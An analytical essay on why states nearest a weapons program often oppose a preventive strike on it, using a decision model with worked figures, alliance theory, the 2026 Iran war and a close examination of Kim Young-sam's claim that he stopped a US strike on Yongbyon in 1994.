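# Why frontline states oppose strikes on a neighbor's weapons program for fear of retaliation

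## Why would the state most threatened by a weapons program oppose a strike on it?

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop another state from getting a military capability, typically a nuclear weapon. (Strategists use "preemption" for an attack that forestalls an imminent assault.) The usual case involves three states. The target state runs the weapons program. The striking power would carry out the attack, and is usually strong and far away. The frontline state is close enough to the target, or has enough within the target's reach, to suffer much of the retaliation, which could be missiles, a blocked sea lane or a cyberattack. It is often the striking power's ally. The same three roles would apply if a government set out to disable a rival's AI project instead of its centrifuges.

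Frontline governments have sometimes argued hardest against a strike, even though the finished weapon would threaten them first and the striking power offers to remove the threat with its own aircraft. Seoul did so in 1994, when Washington considered bombing North Korea's reactors, and the Arab states of the Persian Gulf did so before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to *The Gulf Didn't Want the Iran War* (Cook, 2026), Iran had fired thousands of missiles and drones at its neighbors four weeks into the war.

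A government can fear the weapon more than anyone else does, expect a strike to set the program back, and still be right, by its own standards, to oppose the attack. Critics tend to attribute such opposition to timidity, wishful thinking about the neighbor, or a habit of leaving unpleasant work to allies. These explanations are sometimes correct, but a government can oppose a strike without having any of these flaws.

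### The decision rule

Take a state that wants to keep its own expected losses as low as possible. Four numbers describe its position:

- q is the cut in the chance that the target state gets the weapon, compared with what diplomacy, sanctions or patience would have achieved.
- H is the harm to this state if the target does get the weapon.
- r is the rise in the chance of a counterblow against this state.
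- C is what this state loses if the counterblow comes.

The state favors the strike if

q × H > r × C

and opposes it if the inequality runs the other way.

Let p be the chance that the target gets the weapon if nobody attacks, and let s be the chance that the target hits this state anyway. The state's expected loss is p × H + s × C without a strike and (p − q) × H + (s + r) × C with one. The first minus the second is q × H − r × C, which is the state's gain from the strike, or its loss if the figure is negative.

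Because p drops out, a government's alarm about the program does not by itself determine whether it supports a strike. It may put the chance of a nuclear-armed neighbor at 95 percent and still oppose an attack that would only lower that chance to 90 percent. The baseline s also drops out, so a state that already expects some trouble from the target counts only the extra trouble the strike would bring.

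H is mostly the prospect of living for decades beside a rival that can make nuclear threats, but it also includes the chance that the rival uses a weapon. C includes both the physical damage from missiles and the economic damage when investors, airlines and shipping insurers respond. Juneau (2026) notes in *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium* that the Gulf monarchies' brand rests partly on their reputation as havens of stability. Even a modest barrage can therefore cost them much more than the buildings it destroys.

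Dividing both sides by q × C puts the rule in its more useful form:

H/C > r/q

The left-hand side describes the state, and the right-hand side describes how much retaliation the strike provokes for each unit of prevention. Exposure to the target state raises both H and C, because a capital that would be within range of a future nuclear missile is usually already within range of existing rockets. If a state's exposure doubles, and H and C both double with it, their ratio doesn't change. Calling a state "most threatened" therefore describes only H, and an observer can't tell whether the state will favor a strike without also knowing C.

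A distant power often leans toward striking because distance tends to reduce the harm from retaliation (C) faster than the harm from the weapons program (H). Most retaliation would consist mainly of artillery, drones and short-range missiles, which can't reach a dist­ant power. But a new nuclear state still troubles a faraway power that has allies, bases and an interest in limiting the spread of such weapons. The distant power's H is therefore small, but still larger than its C. This is only a tendency. An exposed state that expected the weapon to end its existence would have an enormous H, and might want the strike more than anyone.

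### A worked example

Suppose a strike would cut the chance of the weapon by q = 0.4 and raise the chance of retaliation by r = 0.5. These figures are illustrative, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Both governments agree on q in every row and on r in every row but the last.

| State and situation | H | C | r | q × H | r × C | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant striking power | 30 | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 3 | Favors, by 9 |
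| Frontline state | 100 | 120 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | Opposes, by 20 |
| Frontline state with strong defenses | 100 | 70 | 0.5 | 40 | 35 | Favors, by 5 |
| Frontline state with partial defenses | 100 | 90 | 0.5 | 40 | 45 | Opposes, by 5 |
| Frontline state already under attack | 100 | 120 | 0.05 | 40 | 6 | Favors, by 34 |

A state gains from the strike only if its ratio H/C exceeds r/q, which is 1.25. The ratio is 5 for the striking power and about 0.83 for the frontline state, so the frontline state opposes the strike even though it fears the weapon more than three times as much as its ally does. The two governments agree on what bombing can do to the program and on the odds of retaliation, and neither has made a mistake. Doubling both H and C for the frontline state, to 200 and 240, would strengthen its opposition, because the expected harm from retaliation (120) would exceed the expected benefit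 of the strike (80) by 40 instead of 20.

In the first two rows, the striking power gains 9 and the frontline state loses 20, so together they are 11 worse off. A striking power that goes ahead in these conditions improves its own position by imposing a larger loss on its ally.

Defenses can change a frontline state's position even if no one's fears change. Interceptors, shelters and pipelines that bypass a threatened strait all lower C, and the state switches from opposing the strike to favoring it once C falls below 80 (because 0.5 × 80 = 40). An ally that sends interceptors only to reassure a nervous neighbor of the target state also weakens that neighbor's reasons for opposing a war.

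When C is 90, a strike leaves the frontline state worse off by 5 and the striking power better off by 9, so a transfer worth between 5 and 9 would make both better off than no strike. The transfer could be money, air defenses or a firmer promise of protection. Such a bargain is possible only up to C = 98, where the frontline state's loss equals the striking power's gain of 9. At the original C of 120, the frontline state would refuse even if the striking power offered its entire gain.

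Even when a strike's benefits are large enough for the striking power to compensate its frontline ally, two problems can prevent a deal. Retaliation comes within days, while compensation comes over years, if at all, and the frontline government may doubt that a later administration will pay. A striking power that doesn't need its ally's consent also has little reason to offer compensation.

In the last row, the target state is already attacking the frontline state. Further strikes can hardly raise the chance of retaliation that is already happening, so r drops close to zero. A government that pleaded against the war one month may therefore urge its ally to finish it the next, even though its fears and values haven't changed. Something similar seems to have happened in the Gulf. By August 2026, according to The Soufan Center's *Widening War Carries Risks for Tehran as Well as Washington* (2026),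 several Gulf states, above all Saudi Arabia, had broken their taboo on direct military retaliation.

The near-zero r is somewhat doubtful because it holds only if the target state has nothing worse in reserve. A target state that has hit airfields but spared refineries and desalination plants can still answer each new strike with worse retaliation. A frontline state already under fire must then again compare a non-negligible r with a C that consists of everything still standing.

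### Opposition and free-riding

A simpler explanation for a frontline state's reluctance is that it wants the program destroyed but would rather another state bore the burden. Economists call this free-riding. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), the classic application of the idea to alliances, treats an alliance's military strength as a public good. Once it exists, it protects every member, including those that contributed nothing, and protecting one more member costs the others little.

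Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two countries, Big Atlantis, which places a high absolute value on defense, and Little Atlantis, which places a lower one. Each buys defense until the next unit would cost more than it is worth to that country, so Big Atlantis buys more. Once they ally, Big Atlantis's defense already gives Little Atlantis more protection than it would have bought alone. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores how spending affects what each country can still afford, Little Atlantis therefore contributes nothing. To test this, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national income and by the share of it they spent on defense in 1964. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.49, statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The United States spent 9 percent of its income on defense and Luxembourg 1.7 percent.

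Exposed states do free-ride. Most of NATO's European members spent a smaller share of national income on defense than the United States did, despite being far nearer the front. But Olson and Zeckhauser's theory also gives two reasons to doubt that free-riding is the main reason frontline states oppose a strike. First, a nation on the enemy's border may value defense more, and in their model a country that values the common good more pays a larger share of its cost. If size were equal, then, the frontline state should lead the campaign for a strike and pay for it. Second, they allow that in all-out war or exceptional insecurity, allies stop cutting back when others do more. A frontline state whose neighbor is about to get a nuclear weapon comes about as close to exceptional insecurity as a country can in peacetime.

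The deeper difference is that the free-rider wants the strike to happen. The well-defended frontline state in the table gains 5 from it. If the striking power asks for a contribution worth 3 and won't attack without it, the state does better to contribute and come out 2 ahead. If the attack will happen regardless, the state can free-ride by claiming it can't afford to contribute, and keep the whole 5. The state with C at 120 would decline the strike even if asked to contribute nothing, and would give up anything less than 20 to prevent it. The strike is a public good for its ally but a public bad for the frontline state. Its effects are non-excludable, as with any public good, so no one can deny the frontline state the benefits or spare it the retaliation.

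Olson and Zeckhauser made a similar point in a footnote. They wrote that when allies want different public goods, some may supply more forces in return for influence over policy, while others may concede on policy so that their partners bear more of the cost. The bargain at C = 90 is a trade of the second kind.

An outsider may find the two kinds of state hard to tell apart because they can behave identically in public. Both refuse the use of their airfields and issue statements deploring escalation. The free-rider even has a motive to deplore it loudly, since the target has less reason to retaliate against a government that has visibly opposed the attack, which lowers that government's r. Better evidence is whether a government privately sends envoys to talk the striking power out of the attack, whether it risks something of its own to stop it, and how it reacts when the striking power loses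 interest. A free-rider would be dismayed by that loss of interest and might then offer to contribute.

### Entrapment and abandonment

A frontline state that opposes a strike is quarreling with the ally that protects it, a drawback that the four-number rule doesn't include. Scholars of alliances describe the state's position in terms of two fears, entrapment (being drawn by an ally into a war it does not want) and abandonment (being left by an ally to face a threat alone). Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, credited the two concepts to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book *The Nuclear Revolution* and built them into a dilemma. Firmly supporting an ally to avoid abandonment makes entrapment more likely, but keeping a distance risks abandonment.

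Much of the writing on entrapment asks whether a reckless small ally can pull a great power into its wars. The evidence that this happens is thin. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have not identified any war that the United States fought because its commitment had emboldened an ally to behave aggressively. That record doesn't reassure a frontline state, which faces the opposite danger of being pulled into its patron's war. A distant patron can usually stay out of its ally's fight, and can write treaty terms that let it do so. The frontline state may not have that choice, because the target state decides whom to hit in return. It can be hit even if it withholds its bases, votes against the war and declares itself neutral.

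The fear of abandonment explains why so much opposition stays quiet. Suppose the frontline government expects open resistance to harm it by L, through cooler relations, slower arms deliveries or a weaker promise of defense, and to cut the chance of the strike by t. In the base case a strike harms it by 20, so speaking up is worthwhile only if t × 20 is greater than L. If resistance has an even chance of succeeding, it reduces the expected harm from a strike by 10. A government that puts L at 12 will therefore stay quiet even though it dreads the strike, so its silence is poor evidence of consent.

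Fear of abandonment also gives a frontline state a reason to support a strike. A state that doubts its patron will stand by it against a nuclear-armed neighbor has a larger H than one that trusts its patron, so it is more willing to see the program bombed while someone is still prepared to do it.

The severity of this dilemma depends on how much each ally needs the other. Snyder argued that it was more severe in the shifting alliances before 1914 than in the NATO of his own day. NATO's European members depended directly on American arms, but the United States had its own strategic interest in keeping those countries out of Soviet hands. It was therefore unlikely to abandon them over a disagreement, which left them freer to oppose it. A frontline state that hosts something its patron values may be similarly free to disagree.

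A frontline government also faces what Snyder described as the problem of pursuing four aims at once: to restrain the ally without alienating it, and to deter the opponent without provoking it. These aims conflict because the government wants the striking power to hold back but may also want the target state to keep believing that an attack is possible, since that belief is one of the few things that might bring it to negotiate. Each public plea for restraint discourages a strike but also weakens that belief.

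### Holding a neighbor hostage

A target state that cannot reach its attacker can depend entirely on threatening to retaliate against a frontline state to deter a strike.

In the table, the target can inflict a loss of only 6 on the striking power. To deter it directly, the target would have to threaten a loss above 24, because 0.5 × 24 cancels the 12 that the striking power hopes to gain. But the target can inflict 120 on the country next door, which is the striking power's ally. If the striking power gives that ally's expected retaliation losses a fraction w of the weight it gives its own, it compares a gain of 12 with a loss of 3 + w × 60, and it holds back once w is above 0.15.

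(If the striking power credited its ally with the benefits of the strike as well, it would weigh the ally's net loss of 20 instead of the 60, and w would have to exceed 0.45. The target state thus gains when its threats make people picture burning cities and forget that the neighbor also stands to be rid of a dangerous weapon.)

A weak state that cannot deter a strong, distant one may threaten to retaliate against a smaller state nearby, in effect holding it hostage. The political scientist Robert Harkavy named this practice "triangular deterrence" in 1998, according to Sobelman (2023) in *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations*. In Sobelman's broader concept, triangular coercion, a coercer that lacks leverage over a resilient adversary pressures a third party that has it, creating a conflict of interest between the third party and the adversary. His cases extend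 well beyond nuclear weapons. Nazi Germany got Britain and France to coerce Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the Soviet Union got the United States to coerce Israel in 1973, but Israel failed to force Lebanon to rein in Hezbollah in the 1990s.

(The similar phrase "triadic coercion" belongs to a neighboring subject. Pearlman and Atzili, whose book of that name is the subject of Northwestern University's *Northwestern author illuminates an evolving feature of the international security landscape*, study how Israel pressed Arab governments to act against armed groups on their soil. There a strong state does the pressing. They argue that it can work only on a host government with enough cohesion and capacity to move against the groups, and a similar condition plausibly applies to hostages: a neighbor with no influence in the striking power's capital can only suffer.)

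The threat can work in two ways. In Harkavy's version, the striking power holds back because it cares what would happen to its ally. In Sobelman's, the frightened ally restrains the striking power by lobbying, refusing cooperation or threatening to leave. A frontline state's opposition to a strike is therefore partly the target's doing, since the target pointed its rockets at the neighbor to produce that opposition. The opposition doesn't show that the neighbor thinks the weapon is harmless.

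Sobelman pointed to the events of March 18 in the Iran war as an example when interviewed for the Oman Observer's *How Iran gained leverage in the war* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Israel bombed Iran's South Pars gas field, and Iran responded by attacking the Ras Laffan gas plant in Qatar and refineries in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Within hours, President Trump announced that Israel would not hit South Pars again as long as Iran stopped striking Qatar. Iran had hurt the United States very little but still got it to limit Israel's choice of targets. The exchange is also relevant to the last row of the table, because it showed that a single new strike could still provoke new and worse retaliation after the Gulf had been under fire for over two weeks.

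The hostage's value depends on w, the weight the striking power gives to the hostage's losses. Lieberman's *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion* treats this as the central weakness of the strategy, because the pressure fails if the stronger state becomes willing to accept harm to the third party. Some leaders have publicly signaled a low w. During the North Korean crisis of 2017, Senator Lindsey Graham reported Trump as telling him that if thousands died in a war, "they're going to die over there." Sobelman cites the remark as part of an effort to frighten China into pressuring Pyongyang, so it may have been said for effect. A frontline state that hears such talk has good reason to object more forcefully, since its ally is evidently not taking its losses into account.

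Analysts had long expected that a cornered Iran would attack the Gulf states and try to close the Strait of Hormuz, as Juneau observes, but that expectation did not prevent the February 28 attack on Iran. The threat did more to limit escalation once the war had begun than to deter the war, and it did not prevent escalation entirely. American strikes resumed on July 8 after Iran hit three tankers, and by July 19 there had been at least eight waves of them, some against non-military targets, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Paths Forward for the Gulf States and Iran* (2026). Juneau nonetheless expects Tehran to build its future deterrence around the threat to Hormuz and the Gulf monarchies, because its network of allied armed groups failed as a deterrent.

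However, a neighbor held hostage restrains the striking power, and pleads for restraint, only while it has something to gain from restraint. The target state must therefore pair its threat with a promise not to attack the neighbor if no strike occurs. If the target attacks its neighbor anyway, or attacks it so thoroughly that little remains to threaten, r falls toward zero and the neighbor loses its reason to oppose further strikes. Carrying out the threat makes the next threat more believable, but it also removes some of the neighbor's reason to argue for peace.

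### What the rule leaves out

In the rule, q and r are known, but governments have to estimate them, and the frontline state and the striking power may reach different estimates from the same facts. In the base case, the frontline state should oppose the strike if r is above one third and favor it if r is below. A striking power that considers the target's threats a bluff, because a large counterblow would be suicidal, might put r at 0.3. On that estimate, the frontline state would compare 40 with 36 and should favor the attack. Allies that seem to have conflicting interests may instead disagree about whether the target would carry out its threats, and there is no reliable way to settle that in advance. In Snyder's account of the problem, a state presumably knows its own preferences but has to estimate its opponent's.

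The same average can also describe very different risks. A C of 120 could mean a fairly certain loss of about that size, or a 90 percent chance of losing 30 and a 10 percent chance of losing 930. A government that refuses to gamble with the country's survival will consider the second prospect worse, even though the averages are equal. This doesn't necessarily lead it to oppose a strike, because H also includes a small chance of catastrophe, and a cautious government has to decide which of the two risks it fears more.

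Timing also matters, because retaliation would come within hours or weeks and the harm from the weapon over decades. The well-defended frontline state favored the strike by 40 to 35, but if its leaders discount the distant harm by a fifth, they compare 32 with 35 and oppose it. The time horizon also affects q, because bombs destroy buildings more readily than knowledge, and a target state that rebuilds may get the weapon later instead of never. A strike that cuts the chance by 0.4 over five years might cut it by only 0.1 over twenty, and the same state would then compare 10 with 35. Two allies could therefore accept every technical estimate and still disagree because one is planning for five years and the other for twenty.

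Finally, leaders decide whether to oppose a strike, and their interests can differ from their country's. Snyder deliberately left out domestic politics to keep his theory simple, and the decision rule leaves it out too. A president with two years left in office would be held responsible for all of the retaliation but for very little of the threat from the weapon, which a successor would have to live with. That gives the president a reason to oppose a strike, whatever the balance of risks for the country. A ruler whose domestic enemies get money and arms from the target state could have the opposite bias, and might welcome a war that weakened their sponsor even if missiles hit his own capital.

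## Did South Korea stop the United States from bombing Yongbyon in 1994?

Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president from 1993 to 1998, said several times after leaving office that he had prevented an American attack on North Korea by talking Bill Clinton out of it by phone. If he was right, a frontline state's objection was enough to stop a much stronger ally from attacking.

The evidence doesn't support the story as Kim told it. The Pentagon had a detailed plan to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, but Defense Secretary William Perry chose not to present it at the meeting where Clinton was to decide what to do next. Former president Jimmy Carter then got North Korea to agree to freeze its nuclear program, which removed the reason for a strike. Kim may well have protested that June, but for reasons given below, my best guess is that he was objecting to preparations for war, which he mistook for a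 decision to bomb.

### From the fuel rods to the freeze

North Korea had been running a small research reactor at Yongbyon, about 90 kilometers north of Pyongyang, and in the spring of 1994 it prepared to remove the fuel rods. Ashton Carter, who was an assistant secretary of defense in 1994, said in Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* that the rods contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. North Korea first had to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. After that it could hide the plutonium anywhere, so an attack on Yongbyon would be useful only for a limited time.

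In March 1994, at inter-Korean talks in Panmunjom, the North's delegate Pak Young-soo threatened that war would turn Seoul into a "sea of fire" (Financial News, 2026). This was the kind of hostage threat that Sobelman and Harkavy describe, because the North threatened Seoul while much of the pressure on Pyongyang came from Washington.

South Korea's defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry in April that "if there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out," according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), a research group that collects declassified records. Rhee recalled that the Korean War had caused two million casualties and said that a new one would be 100 times worse. That would be 200 million casualties, far more than the peninsula's population, so he was expressing dread rather than giving an estimate. Perry replied that he saw no imminent danger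 of war and that the United States would neither start nor provoke one, but that the allies shouldn't invite one by being weak. Rhee agreed. The exchange shows how much Seoul thought it could lose in a war, but Rhee wasn't responding to a proposed strike.

By June 3 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the site, had told the United Nations that the continuity of its safeguards was broken. Clinton telephoned Kim, who was visiting Moscow, and the two presidents agreed to seek Security Council sanctions, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Telephone Conversations* (1994).

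Sanctions carried a risk of war too. The head of the North Korean delegation had told Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, that Pyongyang might treat them as an act of war. The United Nations had fought in the Korean War, which had ended only in an armistice, and North Korea would regard sanctions as a violation of it. Gallucci recalled in an interview quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Last Korean Meltdown* that he found the threat plausible. Kim had therefore endorsed a policy that could have led to the war his defense minister feared.

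On June 16 Perry and General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met Clinton and his advisers in the White House to discuss how to protect South Korea if sanctions led North Korea to attack. Perry offered three options for reinforcing the 37,000 American troops there. The Pentagon preferred the middle option, which was to send 10,000 more troops, F-117 stealth aircraft, long-range bombers and another aircraft carrier group, and to evacuate some American citizens from Seoul.

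The reinforcements were meant to deter an invasion, but they could also have triggered one. American intelligence analysts believed that North Korea's main lesson from the 1991 Gulf War was never to give the United States time to build up its forces. Gallucci compared the danger to 1914, when each side's precautions against surprise attack brought both closer to war.

Jimmy Carter had gone to Pyongyang as a private citizen to see North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, and called the White House during the meeting to report a breakthrough. Gallucci remembered the call arriving before Clinton had chosen an option. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* says instead that Clinton decided that day to send substantial reinforcements. Clinton's public remarks at 5:45 that afternoon fit Gallucci's memory better. *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on North Korea* (1994),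 in the Public Papers of the Presidents, shows that he promised "appropriate steps" to protect the troops but announced no deployment. He also said that consultations on sanctions would continue until it was clear what North Korea meant.

On June 22, North Korea formally confirmed that it would not put new fuel in the reactor or reprocess the old fuel during a new round of talks, and that IAEA inspectors and their equipment would stay. In return, Clinton suspended the drive for sanctions. He thanked Jimmy Carter for his role and did not mention one for Kim, although he welcomed the planned meeting between the two Korean leaders.

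### The plan to bomb the reactor

Perry had ordered the strike plan that spring. In Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003), Ashton Carter wrote that the plan relied on conventional precision weapons and that the planners were confident of collapsing the reactor and entombing the plutonium. They studied each building at the site, including the fuel plant, the reprocessing plant and the reactors still under construction. Carter told Frontline that tactical aircraft, strategic bombers or cruise missiles could each have carried out the strike.

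Like the Chernobyl reactor, the one at Yongbyon used graphite, which burns, so a careless attack might have started a fire that carried radioactive material downwind. The planners believed they could avoid this too. Perry thought the plan was impressive. The Air Force and Navy could carry it out on a few days' notice, with little risk to American lives during the attack itself.

A strike risked retaliation from North Korea, which had about a million soldiers near the border and thousands of guns aimed at Seoul. Ashton Carter's idea was to warn Pyongyang in advance that retaliation would end the regime. But he admitted that nobody could assure the president that North Korea would hold back, because it said it would retaliate and the United States "would be calling their bluff."

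Perry reviewed the strike plan with his commanders on June 14 but left it out of his briefing to Clinton two days later. "I concluded that was too likely to start a war," he said in a 1999 interview quoted by The Daily Beast. He kept the plan in reserve in case sanctions failed. Ashton Carter considered the same plan and its dangers but thought the risk was worth taking, because a nuclear-armed North Korea seemed to him a greater risk. He said in 2003 that he had felt this way at the time and still did.

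The planning was serious. Perry and Ashton Carter later wrote that they had spent much of the first half of 1994 preparing for war. According to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, which reported on their article, they also had plans to mobilize hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that would probably have followed a strike. But having these plans did not mean the United States was about to carry them out. On June 16, Clinton's advisers were still discussing whether to send the first 10,000 troops.

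### How large a war did the planners expect?

The most widely quoted estimate, from the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, is about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war. Oberdorfer traces this estimate to a briefing that Perry and senior officers gave Clinton in May 1994. The figures include the wounded as well as the dead, but not civilians or North Koreans.

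Other estimates include both soldiers and civilians on all sides. Ashton Carter spoke of "many, many tens of thousands of deaths," while The Daily Beast gives a prediction of at least one million casualties. The Daily Beast's figure is compatible with Oberdorfer's, which total 542,000 without civilians or the North Korean army. Carter's estimate is harder to reconcile with one million casualties. If even one in ten died, there would be 100,000 deaths, which is at the very top of what "tens of thousands" can mean. Carter also expected the allies to destroy North Korea's forces within a few weeks, and a war that short would cause fewer casualties than one still going after 90 days.

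Kim gave a far higher figure at a 2003 press conference, where he spoke of tens of millions of South Koreans killed and injured, as well as the collapse of the economy.

Some of the supporting numbers are upper limits. The Daily Beast reports that the North has 11,000 artillery guns, which could fire as many as 300,000 shells an hour at Seoul. Reaching that rate would require every gun to have the range to hit the city and to fire about 27 shells an hour, with none lost or busy firing at the opposing army.

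All of these figures describe what would happen in a full war, but none gives the chance that bombing Yongbyon would start one. They are estimates of C in the decision rule. Because r was unknown, Perry and Ashton Carter could accept the same estimates and still disagree about a strike. The casualty estimates also applied to more than a strike, since sanctions and reinforcements might have led to the same war.

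The casualty estimates do show how unevenly the losses would have fallen. South Koreans make up about nine in ten of Oberdorfer's military casualties, and civilian casualties in Seoul would have added to the South Korean total. But the United States was much more exposed than an ordinary distant power, because it had 37,000 troops in the country and could expect 52,000 casualties. Washington therefore had its own reasons to avoid a war, and it is hard to tell how much the prospect of Korean deaths influenced it.

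### Kim's changing story

Kim told the story of the telephone call to the press at least three times. The earliest was a May 2000 interview with the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh, which survives in an English summary in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May, 2000* (2000). Fox News' *Clinton and Former South Korean President Argued Over Attacking North* covered a 2003 press conference, and Na's *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994* (2009) reported a radio interview.

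| | 2000 (Nautilus Institute) | 2003 (Fox News) | 2009 (Na) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | One | One | Two |
| Other ships | "Warships," no number | Seven cruisers and destroyers | 33 destroyers |
| Length of the argument | 32 minutes | Sometimes over 40 minutes | – |
| Who heard that no soldier would fight | Ambassador James Laney | Clinton | – |

Some of these differences are harmless. Kim could have made the remark about soldiers to both men, and an argument might have continued over several calls. But nothing explains why the fleet in Kim's account grew from eight ships in 2003 to 35 in 2009. It's also unlikely that two carriers were already waiting offshore for the order to attack, because sending another carrier group was one of the options Clinton was still considering on June 16.

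The dates are a bigger problem, because they imply a very odd sequence of events. In the 2000 version, a White House team arrived in Seoul three days after the call, around the time Jimmy Carter stopped there on his way north. Carter was in Pyongyang by June 16, so the call would have been on about June 12 or earlier. According to Kim in 2003, Clinton said he would launch an immediate bombardment. Clinton would therefore have announced the attack before Perry's June 14 session with his commanders, before choosing any reinforcements, and with American families still in Seoul. Perry would then have gone to the June 16 meeting and left out an operation that the president had already decided on and abandoned.

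The account from 2000 also contains a more believable explanation. Kim said he had learned that Laney, the American ambassador, was about to announce the departure of embassy staff's relatives. Kim regarded this as a step the United States takes on the eve of a war, so he summoned Laney and told him that he wouldn't move "even a single soldier" of his 650,000 troops if bombing Yongbyon led to war. No independent account of the conversation has turned up, but Washington was considering an evacuation. Kim may have inferred from this that bombing was imminent, protested to Laney and then to Clinton, and later remembered his protest as the reason the United States didn't bomb.

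Kim had good reason to object to an evacuation even if no strike was planned. North Korea could have taken it as a sign of a coming attack and attacked first. With fewer Americans in Seoul, Washington would also have expected fewer American deaths in a war. A South Korean president who wanted his ally to share the danger would have preferred that American families stay, although Kim never gave this as his reason.

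Kim's threat to withhold South Korean soldiers was weaker than it sounds. The strike plan relied on American aircraft and missiles and required no South Korean troops. If North Korea had responded by shelling Seoul or crossing the border, Kim could hardly have kept his army out of the fighting. He could, however, credibly threaten to break publicly with Washington at the start of a war that both armies had planned to fight together.

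Kim Young-sam also had a motive to embellish the story. The 2000 interview appeared less than three weeks before his successor, Kim Dae-jung, was due to hold the first summit between the two Koreas. Kim Young-sam had arranged a summit for July 1994, but Kim Il Sung died before it could take place. Kim Young-sam may have wanted to remind voters that he too had kept the peace. This is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though it doesn't make the story false.

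### The telephone records

The Clinton Presidential Library's *Memcon w/ Pres Kim of South Korea 14 Jul* (1994) contains records of seven conversations between the two presidents from December 1993 to December 1994. Officials wrote them up from notes, so they aren't word-for-word transcripts. The library initially withheld them on national security grounds.

Only two of the seven date from May, June or July 1994. The first is a 15-minute call on June 22. Clinton explained the freeze, and Kim Young-sam welcomed it and said that 93 percent of South Koreans in a recent poll supported his own meeting with Kim Il Sung. Clinton told him to call at any hour. Neither man mentioned a strike, an evacuation or an earlier quarrel.

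The second is the call of July 14, six days after Kim Il Sung's death, which lasted 22 minutes. The presidents discussed the succession in Pyongyang and the next round of talks. Kim said that there was "no problem whatsoever" in the cooperation between the two countries' forces, and he urged patience. He didn't refer to any attack that the two had argued over. (At one point the notes have Kim speaking twice in a row, so a remark by Clinton may be missing.)

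The file is too incomplete to refute Kim, although it seems to on a quick reading. It has no notes of the June 3 call to Moscow, which the White House announced that day. On June 16 Clinton told reporters that he had consulted Kim "in recent days," which may refer to June 3 or to a later conversation. In August Kim spoke of matters that the two had discussed "many times by letter and telephone," an odd way to describe the handful of calls now on record. There could well have been a call in the second week of June, when Kim's account of 2000 would place it.

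The notes are missing, so a conversation, even an angry one, could have taken place. But their absence doesn't make it more likely that Clinton used the conversation to announce an attack, because that claim conflicts with what Perry and Gallucci remembered about June 16.

None of the seven calls lasted 32 minutes, and only one ran past 40. That call, on October 14, 1994, began at 7:23 a.m. in Seoul and lasted 48 minutes. The presidents disagreed at length, but about the nuclear deal, which Kim thought too generous to the North. The Cato Institute's *Laying South Korea's Kim Young-sam to Rest* accepts his claim and cites his memoir for a call from Clinton at dawn. Kim may have combined the early hour and long argument of October with his fears of June, but this is conjecture.

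South Korean records might settle the matter. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Urgent Diplomacy Over 'North Korea Kim Il-sung's Death'* reports that Seoul has opened diplomatic files from 1994 on Kim Il Sung's death and the later talks in Geneva. A South Korean record of a call between June 3 and June 16 would strengthen Kim Young-sam's case considerably, especially if it included what Clinton said.

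### Why no strike came

The best direct evidence is the explanation Perry gave in 1999. He said he had the authority to put the strike before Clinton and believed it would work, but held it back because he thought it would probably start a war. This was a year before Kim's interview with Hankyoreh, so Perry wasn't trying to rebut a Korean claim to have stopped the strike.

Some evidence from the time also suggests that Washington was frightened by where it was heading. A press report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1994) on June 21 described the administration, which had been considering reinforcements, as "nervous about what it saw." The report said the administration had decided to try diplomacy again and would no longer require, as a key condition for high-level talks, that North Korea let monitors take the measurements that could show whether it had diverted plutonium in the past.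 Officials denied any change of policy, and Clinton said on June 22 that he had made no concessions.

Fear of war partly explains why the United States didn't strike, but Perry had only postponed the choice. If North Korea had ignored sanctions and begun reprocessing, he would have had to decide whether to propose the strike after all, and Ashton Carter would presumably have argued for it. Jimmy Carter's visit prevented that by securing a freeze before the Security Council had imposed any sanctions. The visit explains why the question of a strike didn't return that summer, but not why Perry left the strike out of his briefing, since he made that decision before Jimmy Carter called.

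That leaves a limited role for Seoul. No American participant quoted here says that Clinton ordered a strike and then withdrew the order because of Kim. But American officials knew what South Korea stood to lose, since Rhee had told Perry in April, and most of the casualties in their estimates were South Korean. To the extent that those casualties deterred Washington, South Korea's vulnerability helped to protect North Korea, whether or not Kim ever telephoned Clinton.

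During the next nuclear crisis, in January 2003, Perry and Ashton Carter also argued in the New York Times article *The Crisis Last Time* that American strategy toward the North could succeed only with the backing of South Korea and Japan. Two months later, Carter told Frontline that a military option wouldn't be realistic until diplomacy had been tried and had failed, because of relations with the allies who would bear the brunt of a counterattack. He expected the allies to accept one after that. On this view, Seoul could delay a strike by insisting on talks first, but it could not forbid one.

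The crisis ended before Clinton had to choose between bombing the reactor and respecting South Korea's objections, so it is unknown whether Kim Young-sam could have stopped an attack that Clinton wanted.

### Kim's hard line on the deal

Within two months of the freeze, Kim was complaining that Washington was being too soft. On August 16 he told Clinton that no North Korean commitment could be relied on. He wanted special inspections of the suspect sites at Yongbyon before South Korea would help pay for the new reactors the deal offered the North, and objected that American negotiators had failed to secure talks between the two Koreas. Two days later, according to the National Security Archive's documents, American intelligence analysts judged that he was trying to slow the normalization of relations between Washington and Pyongyang.

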